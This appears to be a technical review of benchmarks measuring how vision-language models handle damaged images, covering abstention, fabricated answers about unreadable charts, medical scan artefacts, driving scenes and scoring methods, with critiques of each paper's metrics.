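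A model's probabilities may be uninformative even when they are available. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B's confidence stayed at about 0.999 throughout a test on everyday photographs. That paper averages the probabilities of all the tokens in a reply, which mixes confidence in the answer with fluency in the wording. Bench-C avoids this by comparing only the probabilities of the answer options, so it works only for multiple-choice questions. Compression also shifts the probabilities, so a result for the full model may not hold for the compressed copy that a company installs.

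Selecting sensitive questions inflates Bench-C's average losses, as filtering did in MVI-Bench. For example, if damage lowered accuracy by 20 points on 800 sensitive questions and by one point on 3,200 others, the loss over all 4,000 would be 4.8 points, but a benchmark made up of only the sensitive questions would show a 20-point loss. The selection also inflates the number of changed answers, including those in the 28 cases where accuracy rose.

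## When the evidence is gone, does the model say so?

A resistance rate counts only correct answers, so when damage has destroyed the evidence, it rewards a lucky guess but not an honest abstention.

Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, took 256 photographs of retinas that MedGemma, Google's open medical VLM, had graded correctly for diabetic eye disease, and replaced each one with a black image. MedGemma abstained on all 256, so its kept-correct rate was 0. When they removed the option to abstain, which was the honest answer, the model gave the same letter every time. That letter happened to be right for a quarter of the photographs, so the kept-correct rate rose to 0.25.

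### Unreadable labels in charts

SciFigBench avoids this problem by scoring questions about recoverable and unrecoverable text separately. Oamen and colleagues fade one piece of text in a chart towards grey, then blur it heavily until it is illegible. Without mentioning the blur, they ask a direct question about the text, such as which label appears second in the legend. GPT-4o then judges whether the reply acknowledges that something is unreadable, whether it gives a specific answer, and whether that answer is correct.

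The benchmark's three main scores are:

admittance = replies that admit the problem ÷ questions about unrecoverable text

inductance = correct specific answers ÷ all specific answers about recoverable text

resistance = average score on questions with a false premise (1 for rejecting it, 0.5 for hedging, 0 for accepting it)

Despite its name, the third score is not a resistance rate, because it involves no division by clean accuracy.

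The table gives results for all eight models. Its last column covers false captions, which have their own score.

| Model | Description quality (0–100) | Admittance | Inductance | Resistance | Resistance to false captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 8% | 59% | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2 | 71% | 66% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.4 | 19% | 34% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
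| Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.8 | 15% | 29% | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.9 | 7% | 22% | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 74.4 | 7% | 24% | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.1 | 8% | 14% | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 62.2 | 5% | 15% | 0.21 | 0.05 |

GPT-5.2 writes the best descriptions of the original charts, but it gives a specific answer to 96% of the questions about unrecoverable text. In one chart, the blurred label was "Academic Funding", and GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", a category that appears nowhere in the chart. Its 96% and 8% add up to more than 100% because a reply can do both, for instance by saying that a label is obscured but looks like a certain word. For the same reason, Gemini 3.1 Pro's admittance of 71% doesn't mean that it fabricated only 29% of the time. (A figure caption in the paper gives Gemini 90%, but the table and the text agree on 71%.)

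Across the models, only 5% to 14% of the specific answers about unrecoverable text were correct. If GPT-5.2 falls in that range, its roughly 219 fabricated answers would include 11 to 31 correct ones. Plain accuracy would count those as correct and give a model that always abstained a score of zero.

GPT-5.2 reports the problem more often when it describes a whole chart (23%) than when it answers a direct question (8%). Oamen and colleagues suggest that direct questions push models towards definite answers, perhaps because training rewards helpfulness. But Gemini reports the problem more often when it answers direct questions (71%) than when it describes charts (59%), so the effect isn't general.

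Description quality and admittance tend to rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.83 across the eight models. GPT-5.2 is the exception, and it matters because a buyer who looked only at description quality would choose it.

Inductance counts only the replies that state a specific answer, so a model that answered 10 of the 215 questions about recoverable text and got nine right would score 90%, even though it abstained needlessly on the other 205. Some of Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 could therefore come from attempting fewer questions. Dividing the number of correct answers by all 215 questions would rule this out.

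### False premises and false captions

Each chart has three false-premise questions, one of each type. For the chart of factual errors, the first question refers to a benchmark line at 20 that isn't on the chart. The second assumes that IRCoT QA makes about 20 errors on 2WikiMQA, when the chart shows 14. The third asks whether the differences between two systems are statistically significant, which the chart can't show.

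Most models handle the third type well. Gemma 3 scores 0.93 on it, but only 0.24 on false values and 0.17 on absent elements. It reports that a blurred label is unreadable only 8% of the time. It apparently recognizes when a statistic doesn't appear in charts of a given kind, but seldom detects when a particular chart has lost a label.

Oamen and colleagues conclude that absent elements mislead every model the most, but in their results GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-235B score slightly lower on false values than on absent elements.

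For the false captions, the team took 100 charts and put two or three false claims into each caption, leaving about 70% of it true. The score counts only the false claims that a model's description addresses, and is the share of them on which the description follows the image. Phi-4's descriptions follow the caption on 95% of these claims. Yet all eight models scored higher for description quality with the false captions than with no caption, because the true parts helped them write fuller descriptions, and this outweighed the penalty for repeating false claims. A model's overall quality score can therefore rise even when it repeats errors.

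### Asking for a clearer image

When a chart is damaged, models sometimes point out the damage or ask for a better copy. In *Losing the Plot*, Shin, Sampson and colleagues (2025) counted both these replies and correct answers. Their dataset, CHART-NOISe, has 100 charts, each with a question modeled on Korean university entrance exams that asks for the one false statement about the chart. A reply must identify that statement to count as correct, so one that only asks for a clearer chart is marked wrong.

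The table shows how many answers out of 100 were correct and, in parentheses, how many replies flagged a quality problem. The damage is at severity 4 of 5.

| Damage | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 76 | 88 |
| Defocus blur | 54 (20) | 51 (9) | 50 (11) |
| Gaussian blur | 45 (16) | 54 (11) | 54 (11) |
| Motion blur | 49 (6) | 45 (25) | 77 (0) |
| Altered contrast | 63 (0) | 57 (1) | 57 (1) |
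| Pixelation | 55 (0) | 72 (0) | 79 (0) |

Across the full test's ten kinds of damage, the three models flagged a problem in 115 of 3,000 replies at this severity. Blur accounted for 109 of those flags, but even under blur the models gave more wrong answers (421) than flags.

Accuracy alone would not capture some of this behaviour. When defocus blur increased from severity 2 to severity 4, GPT-4o's correct answers went from 53 to 54, while its flags rose from 6 to 20.

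Individual cells may be unreliable, however. Claude and Gemini have identical accuracy and flag counts under Gaussian blur, altered contrast and impulse noise. Three exact matches in ten rows look more like a copying error than a coincidence.

Shin and colleagues also covered up to 7% of each chart in areas with labels and other important content. Accuracy fell by 10 to 12 points, compared with 2 to 7 points when they covered a corner. The models often didn't mention the covered area, which the paper describes as a tendency towards overconfidence. That may be too harsh, since most answers were still correct and a model that can identify the false statement from the visible part doesn't need to mention the rest. To judge the other cases, we would need to know which questions could still be answered from the covered charts.

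### From a clean image to a black one

Hao and Floresca started with images on which MedGemma had answered correctly and with low uncertainty, then added noise or blur to each one in steps until it was black. MedGemma could abstain at every step.

They also had to decide when to expect a model to abstain. They chose the first severity at which the share of confident, correct answers was no higher than a model could get by always giving the same answer, which is 50% for the yes-or-no questions. The table shows what MedGemma did at that severity.

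| Images | Damage | Still answered | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas | Noise | 64.8% | 37.9% |
| Retinas | Blur | 16.0% | 8.6% |
| Skin lesions | Noise | 100% | 63.6% |
| Skin lesions | Blur | 100% | 65.0% |
| Radiology, yes or no | Noise | 84.4% | 17.2% |
| Radiology, yes or no | Blur | 86.7% | 19.5% |

Hao and Floresca call every answer at this point a "mirage", whether right or wrong. Asadi and colleagues use the word when a model describes an image it never received. Hao and Floresca's label is too broad for the radiology questions. Under noise, 67.2% of replies were still correct, well above 50%, so many of these images probably still contained useful evidence. The threshold describes the whole group of images, so it can't identify when any one of them became unreadable.

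A black image contains no visual evidence, yet MedGemma gave all 346 black images in the skin-lesion test the same diagnosis. With black images, it abstained on only 15 of the 128 radiology questions. It answered 37 of the 128 correctly at every level of noise, including the black image, and the right answer to 34 of those was "no". A resistance rate would count all 37 as perfectly robust.

MedGemma's abstention on the black retina images, the one apparent success, depended on where the abstention option appeared in the list. The model abstained on 100% of these images when the option was in its usual place at the end, but on 0% when Hao and Floresca moved it to the beginning or the middle. If a benchmark always lists the options in the same order, researchers could therefore mistake a model's tendency to choose a certain position for caution.

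### Needless abstention

A model can avoid fabricating by never answering. Ovis, another model in the same study, abstained on all 2,930 clean retina photographs and on 98.6% of the clean radiology questions. Less extreme cases are common. For example, Claude Opus 4 declined to answer 42% of the questions even when Moratelli and colleagues gave it the right retrieved material. In *MedObvious*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) tested whether 17 VLMs could tell if medical images were fit to interpret, and found a related false alarm in which several models reported anomalies in normal images.

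Suppose a benchmark has 100 four-option questions that can still be answered from the damaged image and 100 that can't. The table compares three invented strategies.

| Strategy | Correct where evidence remains | Abstains where it is gone | Plain accuracy | Average of the two rates | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 80% | 0% | 52.5% | 0.40 | 0 |
| Always abstains | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0 |
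| Abstains selectively | 70% | 80% | 37.5% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Plain accuracy ranks the first strategy highest, because 25 of its 100 blind guesses are correct. The average of the two rates ranks selective abstention highest, but a model that never answers still scores 50%. The harmonic mean, which is twice the product of the two rates divided by their sum, is zero for both extreme strategies.

These scores require someone to label each question as answerable or not. A penalty for wrong answers avoids that work. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which beats abstaining only when p is above c ÷ (1 + c). A penalty of one third gives a blind guess among four options an average score of zero, although a lucky guess still earns a point. A penalty of 3 means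 a model should answer only when it is at least 75% sure.

The right penalty depends on what happens after the model abstains. If a user can easily take another photograph, an abstention does little harm. *Answer, Clarify, or Abstain* therefore treats asking for clarification as a third response for medical VLMs, alongside answering and abstaining.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Reasoning before answering raised accuracy on OCR-Robust's charts, but it can also lead a model to answer when it should abstain. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) tested this on ten models that take video, audio and text together. At first, all three inputs present the same subject, such as a barking dog, and the model answers a factual question about it. The options are the right answer, three answers that would be right for other subjects, and abstaining.

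The team then replaced none, one, two or all three of the inputs with unrelated material, which gives eight combinations. With 255 questions and two sets of media, one real and one AI-generated, the benchmark has 4,080 items. Human annotators decided whether the evidence in each item supported an answer. The table compares how often they abstained with how often four models did on the AI-generated set. For each model, the first figure is for answering directly and the second is for reasoning step by step.

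| Inputs replaced | People | Gemini 2.0 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3o-Thinking | VideoLLaMA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7.5 → 3.2% | 5.9 → 2.7% | 2.0 → 2.4% | 0.4 → 0.9% |
| One | 0% | 18.2 → 5.4% | 14.5 → 3.7% | 6.1 → 6.8% | 2.5 → 2.2% |
| Two | 1.2% | 43.8 → 24.2% | 31.4 → 12.8% | 22.6 → 28.4% | 5.0 → 4.7% |
| Three | 97.6% | 81.4 → 50.8% | 70.2 → 42.0% | 61.0 → 69.0% | 14.9 → 12.7% |

Step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini 2.0's accuracy on intact inputs from 90% to 96%, but when all three inputs were replaced, it cut the model's abstention rate from 81% to 51%. Six of the ten models abstained less in that condition when they reasoned first.

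Al Nazi and colleagues nevertheless report that reasoning improved abstention in eight of the ten. Their measure counts both kinds of error:

abstention calibration error = average over the four rows of |model's abstention rate − people's abstention rate|

Gemini 2.0's average error across the four rows is 21.1 points when it answers directly ((7.5 + 18.2 + 42.6 + 16.2) ÷ 4) and 19.6 when it reasons first. Reasoning first lowers the error slightly because needless abstention falls in three rows, which outweighs the worse result in the fourth.

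Over the 2,040 items in the AI-generated set, reasoning reduced Gemini 2.0's needless abstentions by about 260 and increased its missed ones by about 80 (estimates made for this report from the rates). Reasoning therefore made the model worse if a missed abstention does more than about three times as much harm as a needless one.

Models that behave very differently can also get similar scores on this measure. VideoLLaMA2's error is 22.4 points when it answers directly, close to Gemini's 21.1. Yet VideoLLaMA2 hardly ever abstains, while Gemini abstains too often on usable evidence.

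Some of the abstentions in the third row may not have been needless. With two inputs replaced, a model may get an image of a dog, the sound of a bell and text about a guitar, with no indication of which input is the original. Annotators could probably still answer because only one of the options fitted any of the three. When the team removed the options for two Qwen models, accuracy in this condition fell by more than 60 points. Outside a multiple-choice test, abstaining on such contradictory inputs would often be sensible.

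A user could not have relied on the models' confidence as a warning either. Gemini 2.5's average confidence in its answers was 99.7% with intact inputs and 96.9% with all three replaced.

### A composite score for radiology

*MedVIGIL* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines accuracy and caution in a single score for medical models. Its 300 cases and their original questions come from four public sources of medical questions about images. Two radiologists wrote the correct answers, the answer options and the altered versions of the questions, and a third settled their disagreements. A fourth radiologist, who did not help build the test, took it for comparison. Every question has five options, the last of which is a safe response, such as rejecting a false premise or stating that the image is insufficient.

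Variants of the cases bring the total to 2,556 questions. Some reword the question or add a false premise. Others grey out the relevant region of the image, or everything else. The silent-failure rate is the share of false-premise questions on which a model doesn't choose the safe response. These questions leave the images intact, so the rate is closer to SciFigBench's resistance measure than to its admittance measure.

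| Respondent | Accuracy on original cases | Silent-failure rate | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 95.3% | 5.8% | 83.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.7% | 22.0% | 69.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.0% | 22.3% | 66.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.0% | 37.2% | 63.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.0% | 36.8% | 61.3 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 55.3% | 31.5% | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o | 59.3% | 53.0% | 44.1 |

Gemini 3 Flash is more accurate than Flash-Lite on the original cases, but fails silently much more often. Jiang and colleagues also say that silent failures become steadily more common as clinical risk rises, but the figures they quote don't show this. GPT-4o's rate falls from 75.6% in the second-highest risk tier to 68.9% in the highest, and Claude Opus 4.7's rate is lower in the highest tier than in the middle one.

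A separate experiment shows how plain accuracy penalises caution. Without images, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 65.9% to 9.1%, below the 20% expected from guessing. The model probably chose the safe response on many questions, which counts as wrong on the original cases. HuatuoGPT-Vision, a model trained on medical images and text, scored 20.6% without images, almost the same as random guessing, although Jiang and colleagues suggest that its language component holds more medical knowledge.

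The composite is the harmonic mean of three scores from 0 to 100:

- capability, the average accuracy on the original questions and three reworded versions
- safety, which is 100 minus the silent-failure rate, with the highest of five risk tiers weighted eight times as heavily as the lowest
- grounding, which depends on how accuracy changes when only the relevant region is visible and when that region is missing

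A model that always chose the safe response would score 0 for capability, 100 for safety and 50 for grounding. An ordinary average would give it 50, but the harmonic mean gives it 0. A model that never chose the safe response would also get 0, because its safety score would be 0.

The grounding score has a flaw, though. If V is accuracy with only the relevant region visible and M is accuracy with it missing, where the safe response is correct, the formula is:

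grounding = ½ × [(V − M + 50) + M] = ½ × (V + 50)

M cancels out of the formula unless the part in round brackets reaches its limit of 0 or 100. None of the 16 models reached either limit, so admitting that the crucial part of an image was missing had no effect on any model's composite score. The formula also caps grounding at 75, so a model that answered every question correctly would get a composite of 90. Averaging V and M would fix both problems, because for full marks a model would need to read the crucial part of the image when it is there and abstain when it isn't.

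## Do the results carry over to medicine, driving and video?

Software produced nearly all the damage in the benchmarks so far, apart from the real scene and lens conditions in R-Bench. Tests with simulated damage could predict which models will do best in real use and how much accuracy they will lose. The loss is harder to predict because it depends on how strong and how common the damage is in a particular clinic or car.

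### Artefacts in medical scans

Patient movement and equipment limitations can cause distortions in medical images, called artefacts. Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, tested how well models detect disease in such images. (This is not the Cheng who worked on OCR-Robust.) They took 200 brain MRI scans, 200 chest X-rays and 200 optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section. Half the images in each set showed disease. They then used software to add noise, motion, uneven brightness, rotation or cropping at two strengths. Weak artefacts leave the image interpretable, while strong ones are meant to make it ungradable.

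| Images | Accuracy on originals | Relative change with weak artefacts | Strong artefacts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 64.5% | −3.3% | 19.4% |
| Retinal OCT | 60.2% | −9.1% | 12.8% |
| Chest X-ray | 60.4% | −10.5% | 11.5% |

Random guessing would score 50% on this test. On X-rays, a relative loss of 10.5%, or about six percentage points, cuts the models' margin above chance from about 10 points to about 4, so they keep roughly 40% of it. They keep a little under half of their margin on OCT scans and about 85% on MRI. These estimates are rough because the team counted refusals as wrong, so a model that often refuses can score below 50% without misreading any images.

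Refusals may also explain some apparent improvements. Uneven brightness raised GPT-4o's accuracy on brain tumours by 8.9%, and Cheng and colleagues suggest the model may have refused fewer questions about the altered scans. Cropping, probably by removing the blank background around the brain, raised the accuracy of one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 13.3%.

Llama 3.2 11B classified most images as diseased, and MedGemma classified most as normal. Like the invented Model C, models that strongly favor one answer can look resistant because they make little use of the image.

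The low rates for flagging strong artefacts are partly due to the test's design. The older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 94.5% of MRI scans with strong noise but none of the strongly rotated ones. A doctor can turn a rotated scan back, so a model probably shouldn't call it ungradable. The prompt also affects the rates. When the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to answer only "diseased" or "normal", it flagged 5% of the noisy MRI scans, compared with 63% when it could answer freely. (The paper also gives 63% for scans with motion, so one of the two may be an error.) A clinic that allows only those two answers could therefore lose most of the warnings.

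Cheng and colleagues also tested real damage, using retina photographs from a collection covering 147 Chinese hospitals. They compared 100 good photographs with 100 poor but gradable ones, and added 100 that ophthalmologists had labelled ungradable. Most models were less accurate on the poor photographs. MedGemma lost 41% of its accuracy, the largest drop, but it flagged 78% of the ungradable photographs, more than any other model. Some of its loss may come from flagging gradable photographs too, because the scoring counts a quality warning on those as a wrong answer. The good and poor photographs also show different patients, so the losses include any difference in how hard the cases were to diagnose.

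### Damage that radiologists calibrated

*MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) checks more carefully what a damaged image still shows. The benchmark has 24,894 questions, seven kinds of medical image and 18 types of damage. For each type of damage, three radiologists chose a mild level that leaves the diagnostic features intact and a severe level at which diagnosis is difficult but still possible. They then discarded about 8.3% of the items as unsuitable, including images whose damage had wiped out the evidence. A wrong answer on the remaining images should therefore mean that the model failed to use evidence a radiologist could still see.

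The team tested 40 models. The table gives the percentage accuracy of eight of them and the share of clean accuracy each kept under severe damage.

| Model | Clean | Mild | Severe | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-78B | 74.0 | 72.5 | 68.6 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4 | 69.9 | 65.2 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.3 | 0.92 |
| Hulu-Med-14B (medical) | 70.0 | 70.2 | 65.4 | 0.93 |
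| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 69.7 | 67.5 | 61.3 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.0 | 58.9 | 52.5 | 0.86 |
| BAGEL-MoT-7B | 48.3 | 45.2 | 39.9 | 0.83 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 45.3 | 45.2 | 42.2 | 0.93 |

Severe damage lowers the accuracy of all 40 models by 3.1 to 8.6 points, but every model keeps at least 82% of its clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues' description of a "cliff effect", in which performance collapses past a certain level of damage, is therefore too strong. The steeper loss at the severe level also follows from how the radiologists defined the levels, since damage below that level was not supposed to interfere with diagnosis.

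The pattern from OCR-Robust carries over. Across the 40 models, clean accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.96 with accuracy under severe damage but only 0.17 with the share of accuracy kept (both calculated from the published scores). A hospital could use clean scores to choose among these models, but not to predict which one will lose the largest share of its accuracy.

The damage that reduces accuracy most is specific to medical imaging. Artefacts from an MRI scan with too few measurements or a CT scan from too few angles, for example, reduce it more than changes in brightness and contrast do. Liu and colleagues suspect that models rarely met such artefacts in training, because ordinary photographs don't contain them. A general benchmark with blur, fog and JPEG compression would not reveal this weakness. The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because CT artefacts occur only in CT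 questions, which may be harder to begin with.

Questions about treatment lost the least accuracy, and the paper calls this ability the most resilient. A simpler explanation is that the image contributes little to these questions. One of the benchmark's sources is MedXpertQA, where leading models scored well above chance without images. The radiologists removed questions that seemed answerable from the text alone, but people can miss patterns that a model uses. Testing the models without images would have caught more of these questions. Many open models also scored so low on treatment questions to begin with that their accuracy could hardly fall.

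### Confidence in damaged scans

MedQ-Deg also measures whether models become less sure as images get worse. The team asked each question ten times and treated agreement among the ten answers as confidence:

confidence = 1 − uncertainty of the ten answers

calibration shift = average confidence − accuracy

The uncertainty formula is the same as in the blurred-chart example, applied to the share of the ten answers each option received. A positive shift is supposed to mean overconfidence. Liu and colleagues report that the shift was positive for every model and grew with the damage. They call this the "AI Dunning-Kruger Effect", after the tendency of unskilled people to overrate themselves.

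The result is less strange than the name suggests. If damage lowers a model's accuracy by six points and its answers stay equally consistent, the shift grows by exactly six points. That growth means only that the model's consistency did not fall with its accuracy, which is still a problem in a clinic.

Zero is also the wrong reference point for good calibration. Suppose a model choosing among four options picks the right one 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. Its choice frequencies match its accuracy perfectly, yet this formula gives it a confidence of about 0.32 and a shift of −0.38. So a positive shift is good evidence of overconfidence, but its size can't be read as a gap between two probabilities.

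### Models as judges of image quality

Cheng and colleagues suggest that future systems could check an image's quality before attempting a diagnosis. It is doubtful that a VLM could do this check. *Can MLLMs Perceive and Describe Medical Image Quality Beyond Scores?* (2025) tested 23 models on its benchmark, *MedQ-Bench*, and found that they fell short of human experts, especially at noticing mild damage.

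In *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias*, Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer (2026) asked 16 open models to rate medical images from 1 to 5. They compared each model's average rating for clean images with its average under seven types of damage. Pixelation lowered the ratings most, by 20.6% on average, while altered brightness lowered them by only 0.8%. A model should give pixelated scans lower ratings, although the paper describes this effect as reduced performance. It is more worrying that damage sometimes raised the rating. InternVL3.5-14B, for instance, rated one set of mammograms 31% higher after the team added impulse noise, which scatters bright and dark specks over the image. Ouaari and colleagues suggest that the model may have mistaken the noise for clinical features.

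They then left the images clean and added one sentence to the prompt. Saying that the image came from a world-class institution raised ratings by an average of 17.2%, and saying that it came from an old device lowered them by 14.7%. These sentences changed the ratings almost as much as pixelation did. A device's age is weak evidence about image quality, and it shouldn't change the rating much when the model has the image itself.

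Percentage changes are a poor way to compare models on this scale. LLaVA-Mistral-7B gave clean images an average rating of 1.5, so its ratings could fall by at most 34% but could more than triple. MedGemma-27B started at 4.0, so its ratings could fall by 75% but rise by only 25%. MedGemma's large falls and the largest rise in the study (96%, for InternVL3.5-8B on mammograms) may partly reflect each model's average rating for clean images. No expert rated the images, so the study shows how far the ratings moved but not which were right.

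### Driving

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, a benchmark with 19,200 video frames and 20,498 question-answer pairs. The questions cover four tasks: perceiving the scene, predicting what other road users will do, planning, and explaining the car's behaviour. The benchmark tests models on them in 17 settings, including clean images, degraded images and text with no image. MedQ-Deg lacks this no-image baseline.

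*Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) summarises the main finding, which is that VLMs often give plausible answers about a road scene without basing them on the image. This is easy to do on the DriveLM-nuScenes dataset, where "going straight" is the right answer to about 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's behaviour.

Because "going straight" is the correct answer to 78.6% of the questions, a model that always gives that answer would score 78.6% in every setting. The same imbalance can hide a serious failure in a model that does use the image. Suppose that on 1,000 clean questions a model gets all 786 "going straight" cases right and 64 of the other 214. In fog, it always answers "going straight". Its overall accuracy falls from 85.0% to 78.6%, a respectable resistance rate of 0.92, but its accuracy on turns and other manoeuvres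 falls from 30% to zero. Calculating accuracy separately for each type of manoeuvre and then averaging the results would reveal the failure.

DriveBench also criticises the use of GPT models to grade open-ended answers without clear context or a rubric. An answer such as "slow down and watch for pedestrians" fits almost any street. A grader that isn't told what the scene contains, or which details matter, may give it a good mark even if the model failed to detect the cyclist ahead.

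### Errors that outlast the damage

A car's camera supplies a stream of images, so a clear frame often follows a blurred one. A brief failure may then do little harm if the model corrects itself. *DIQ-H* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do so. In the paper's illustration, blur in one frame makes a model describe a red car as a blue truck, and the model continues to describe a blue truck after the picture clears.

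DIQ-H has more than 500 image sequences with questions along the way. Its 12 types of simulated damage include motion blur, sensor noise and video compression. The damage comes early in some sequences, late in others and intermittently in the rest. The benchmark's main new measure is:

recovery rate = errors that the model has corrected by its final answer ÷ all errors observed

| Model | Hallucination rate | Recovery rate |
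|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.7% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.2% | 75.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.1% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3 90B | 19.8% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.3% | 52.4% |
| LLaVA-7B | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Phi-3-Vision | 31.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-4o had the highest recovery rate of the 16 models, at 78.5%. All 16 date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current systems. The paper also gives LLaVA-7B's hallucination rate without damage, 16.9%, so the damage does affect how often the model hallucinates.

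It is less clear that the remaining errors persist because of the earlier damage. Some clean frames are hard, and a model may get them wrong whatever came before. Suppose GPT-4o makes 100 errors and fails to correct 21 or 22 of them. If it would get 18 of those wrong even if it saw only the clean frame, the early damage accounts for three or four. Lin and colleagues do not report a control in which the models see only the clean frames. Across the 16 models, those with lower hallucination rates tend to have higher recovery rates (rank correlation 0.93, calculated from the published table), as one would expect if the recovery rate mostly measured general accuracy.

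The paper also gives each model a single recovery rate that combines sequences damaged early with sequences damaged late. Recovery has a clear meaning when the damage comes early and the last frames are clean. When the damage comes late, the final answer is about a degraded frame, so a wrong answer is little evidence of whether an earlier error persisted.

The comparison between models has two further problems. The benchmark adjusts how strongly it damages the images according to each model's performance as the test goes on, so the models didn't all face the same images. The formula increases the damage both when a model is more accurate and when it hallucinates more, although the accompanying explanation links stronger damage to poor performance. The reference answers are also uncertain, because a small model, Qwen-VL-7B, wrote them. Lin and colleagues filtered out its inconsistent answers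 and report a 15.3% improvement in accuracy, but they don't give the remaining error rate. If a reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is counted as hallucinating.

### Simulated and real damage

Liu and colleagues tested whether their simulated damage predicts results on real damage. They ran models on 2,000 questions about clinical images with real quality problems and compared the rankings with those from simulated damage. Only a few neighbouring models changed places, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers conclude that scores on simulated damage reliably indicate how models rank in real clinical use.

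The agreement is encouraging but doesn't show that the simulation was necessary. The 40 models range from 43% to 74% in clean accuracy, and their clean ranking predicts their ranking under severe simulated damage almost perfectly. It would probably predict their ranking on real damage too. Showing that the filters add information would require simulated scores to predict scores on real damage better than clean scores do.

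The paper shows the rankings in a chart but doesn't give a correlation or the source of the real images. Liu and colleagues describe GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 as dominating the chart, but GPT-5.1 ranks only eleventh under severe damage in their full results, so the chart seems to include only some of the models or use a different average.

Their other evidence is a map of image features from BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text. Within each kind of scan, real and simulated images overlap on the map. But the features may mostly encode the kind of scan, so a blurred MRI scan and a noisy one could sit close together even though the damage is different.

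None of this tests whether simulated damage predicts the size of the loss. A filter could preserve the order of the models and still lower every score by three points when real damage would lower it by ten. DIQ-H can't test this because all its damage is simulated, and the real retina photographs in the artefact study have no clean versions. Repeat scans could provide the missing pairs. When a patient moves and the technician scans again, the hospital has a damaged and a clean image of the same anatomy from the same visit. Researchers could measure how much accuracy a model loses between the two, then add simulated motion to the clean scan and check whether the loss is the same.

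## How should a resistance result be produced and read?

A resistance rate is meaningful only if the two runs differ in nothing but the damage. Both runs therefore need the same questions, whereas R-Bench uses a separate set for each level of damage.

The prompt, the option order and the decoding settings (which control how the model picks each token) also have to stay the same. MedGemma's abstention on black retina images, for instance, depended entirely on the order of the options. Random damage has to be the same for every model too. Zafar and colleagues shuffled each image once and gave every model that copy.

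Keeping the settings fixed doesn't require removing all randomness from the answers. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most probable token, which makes its scores steadier. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to steady the scores, because doing so changes the model under test. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies evenly across questions from one third to 100%. It would score 67% on average with ordinary sampling and 75% at temperature zero. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces the noise without changing the model.

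### Repeating the clean run

A second run on the clean images shows how much the answers vary without any damage. The variation can be small, as in *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), where three runs of Qwen3-VL-8B at temperature zero had a standard deviation below 0.5 points on every task measured. But *VISTA* (2026), which describes a visual reasoning system, reports scores of 61.5%, 61.5% and 66.7% from three runs on the benchmark BabyVision.

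As the SHALE results suggested, this variation can lower the kept-correct rate even when accuracy doesn't change. Suppose that in a second clean run, 25 of Model A's right answers become wrong and 25 of its wrong answers become right. Its accuracy is still 90%, but it has kept only 875 of its 900 correct answers, a rate of 0.97. The baseline for its kept-correct rate of 0.77 on degraded images should therefore be 0.97 rather than 1.

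Repeated runs do not measure a second source of uncertainty, the choice of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that each give the same answers on every run and get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right. Every rerun would show the same two-point lead, but a different 100 questions could easily reverse it. *VANTAGE-Bench* includes the same warning about its own repeated runs.

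### Counting every kind of reply

Of Model A's 1,000 replies to questions about degraded images, 280 are not correct. Suppose 170 of these are wrong answers, 80 are abstentions and 30 contain no option that the scoring program can read. If a team leaves out the unreadable replies, A's accuracy rises from 72% to 74.2%. If it also leaves out the abstentions, A's accuracy rises to 80.9% and its resistance rate to 0.90, the same as Model B's. The team can avoid inflating these scores by keeping all 1,000 questions in the denominator and reporting the three counts separately.

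The result also depends on whether full replies or only the chosen answers are compared. When Zafar and colleagues shuffled the images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's full replies matched the originals only 0.3% of the time, which made the model look extremely sensitive to the picture. But its chosen answers matched 52% of the time. Most of the apparent sensitivity came from small differences in long explanations.

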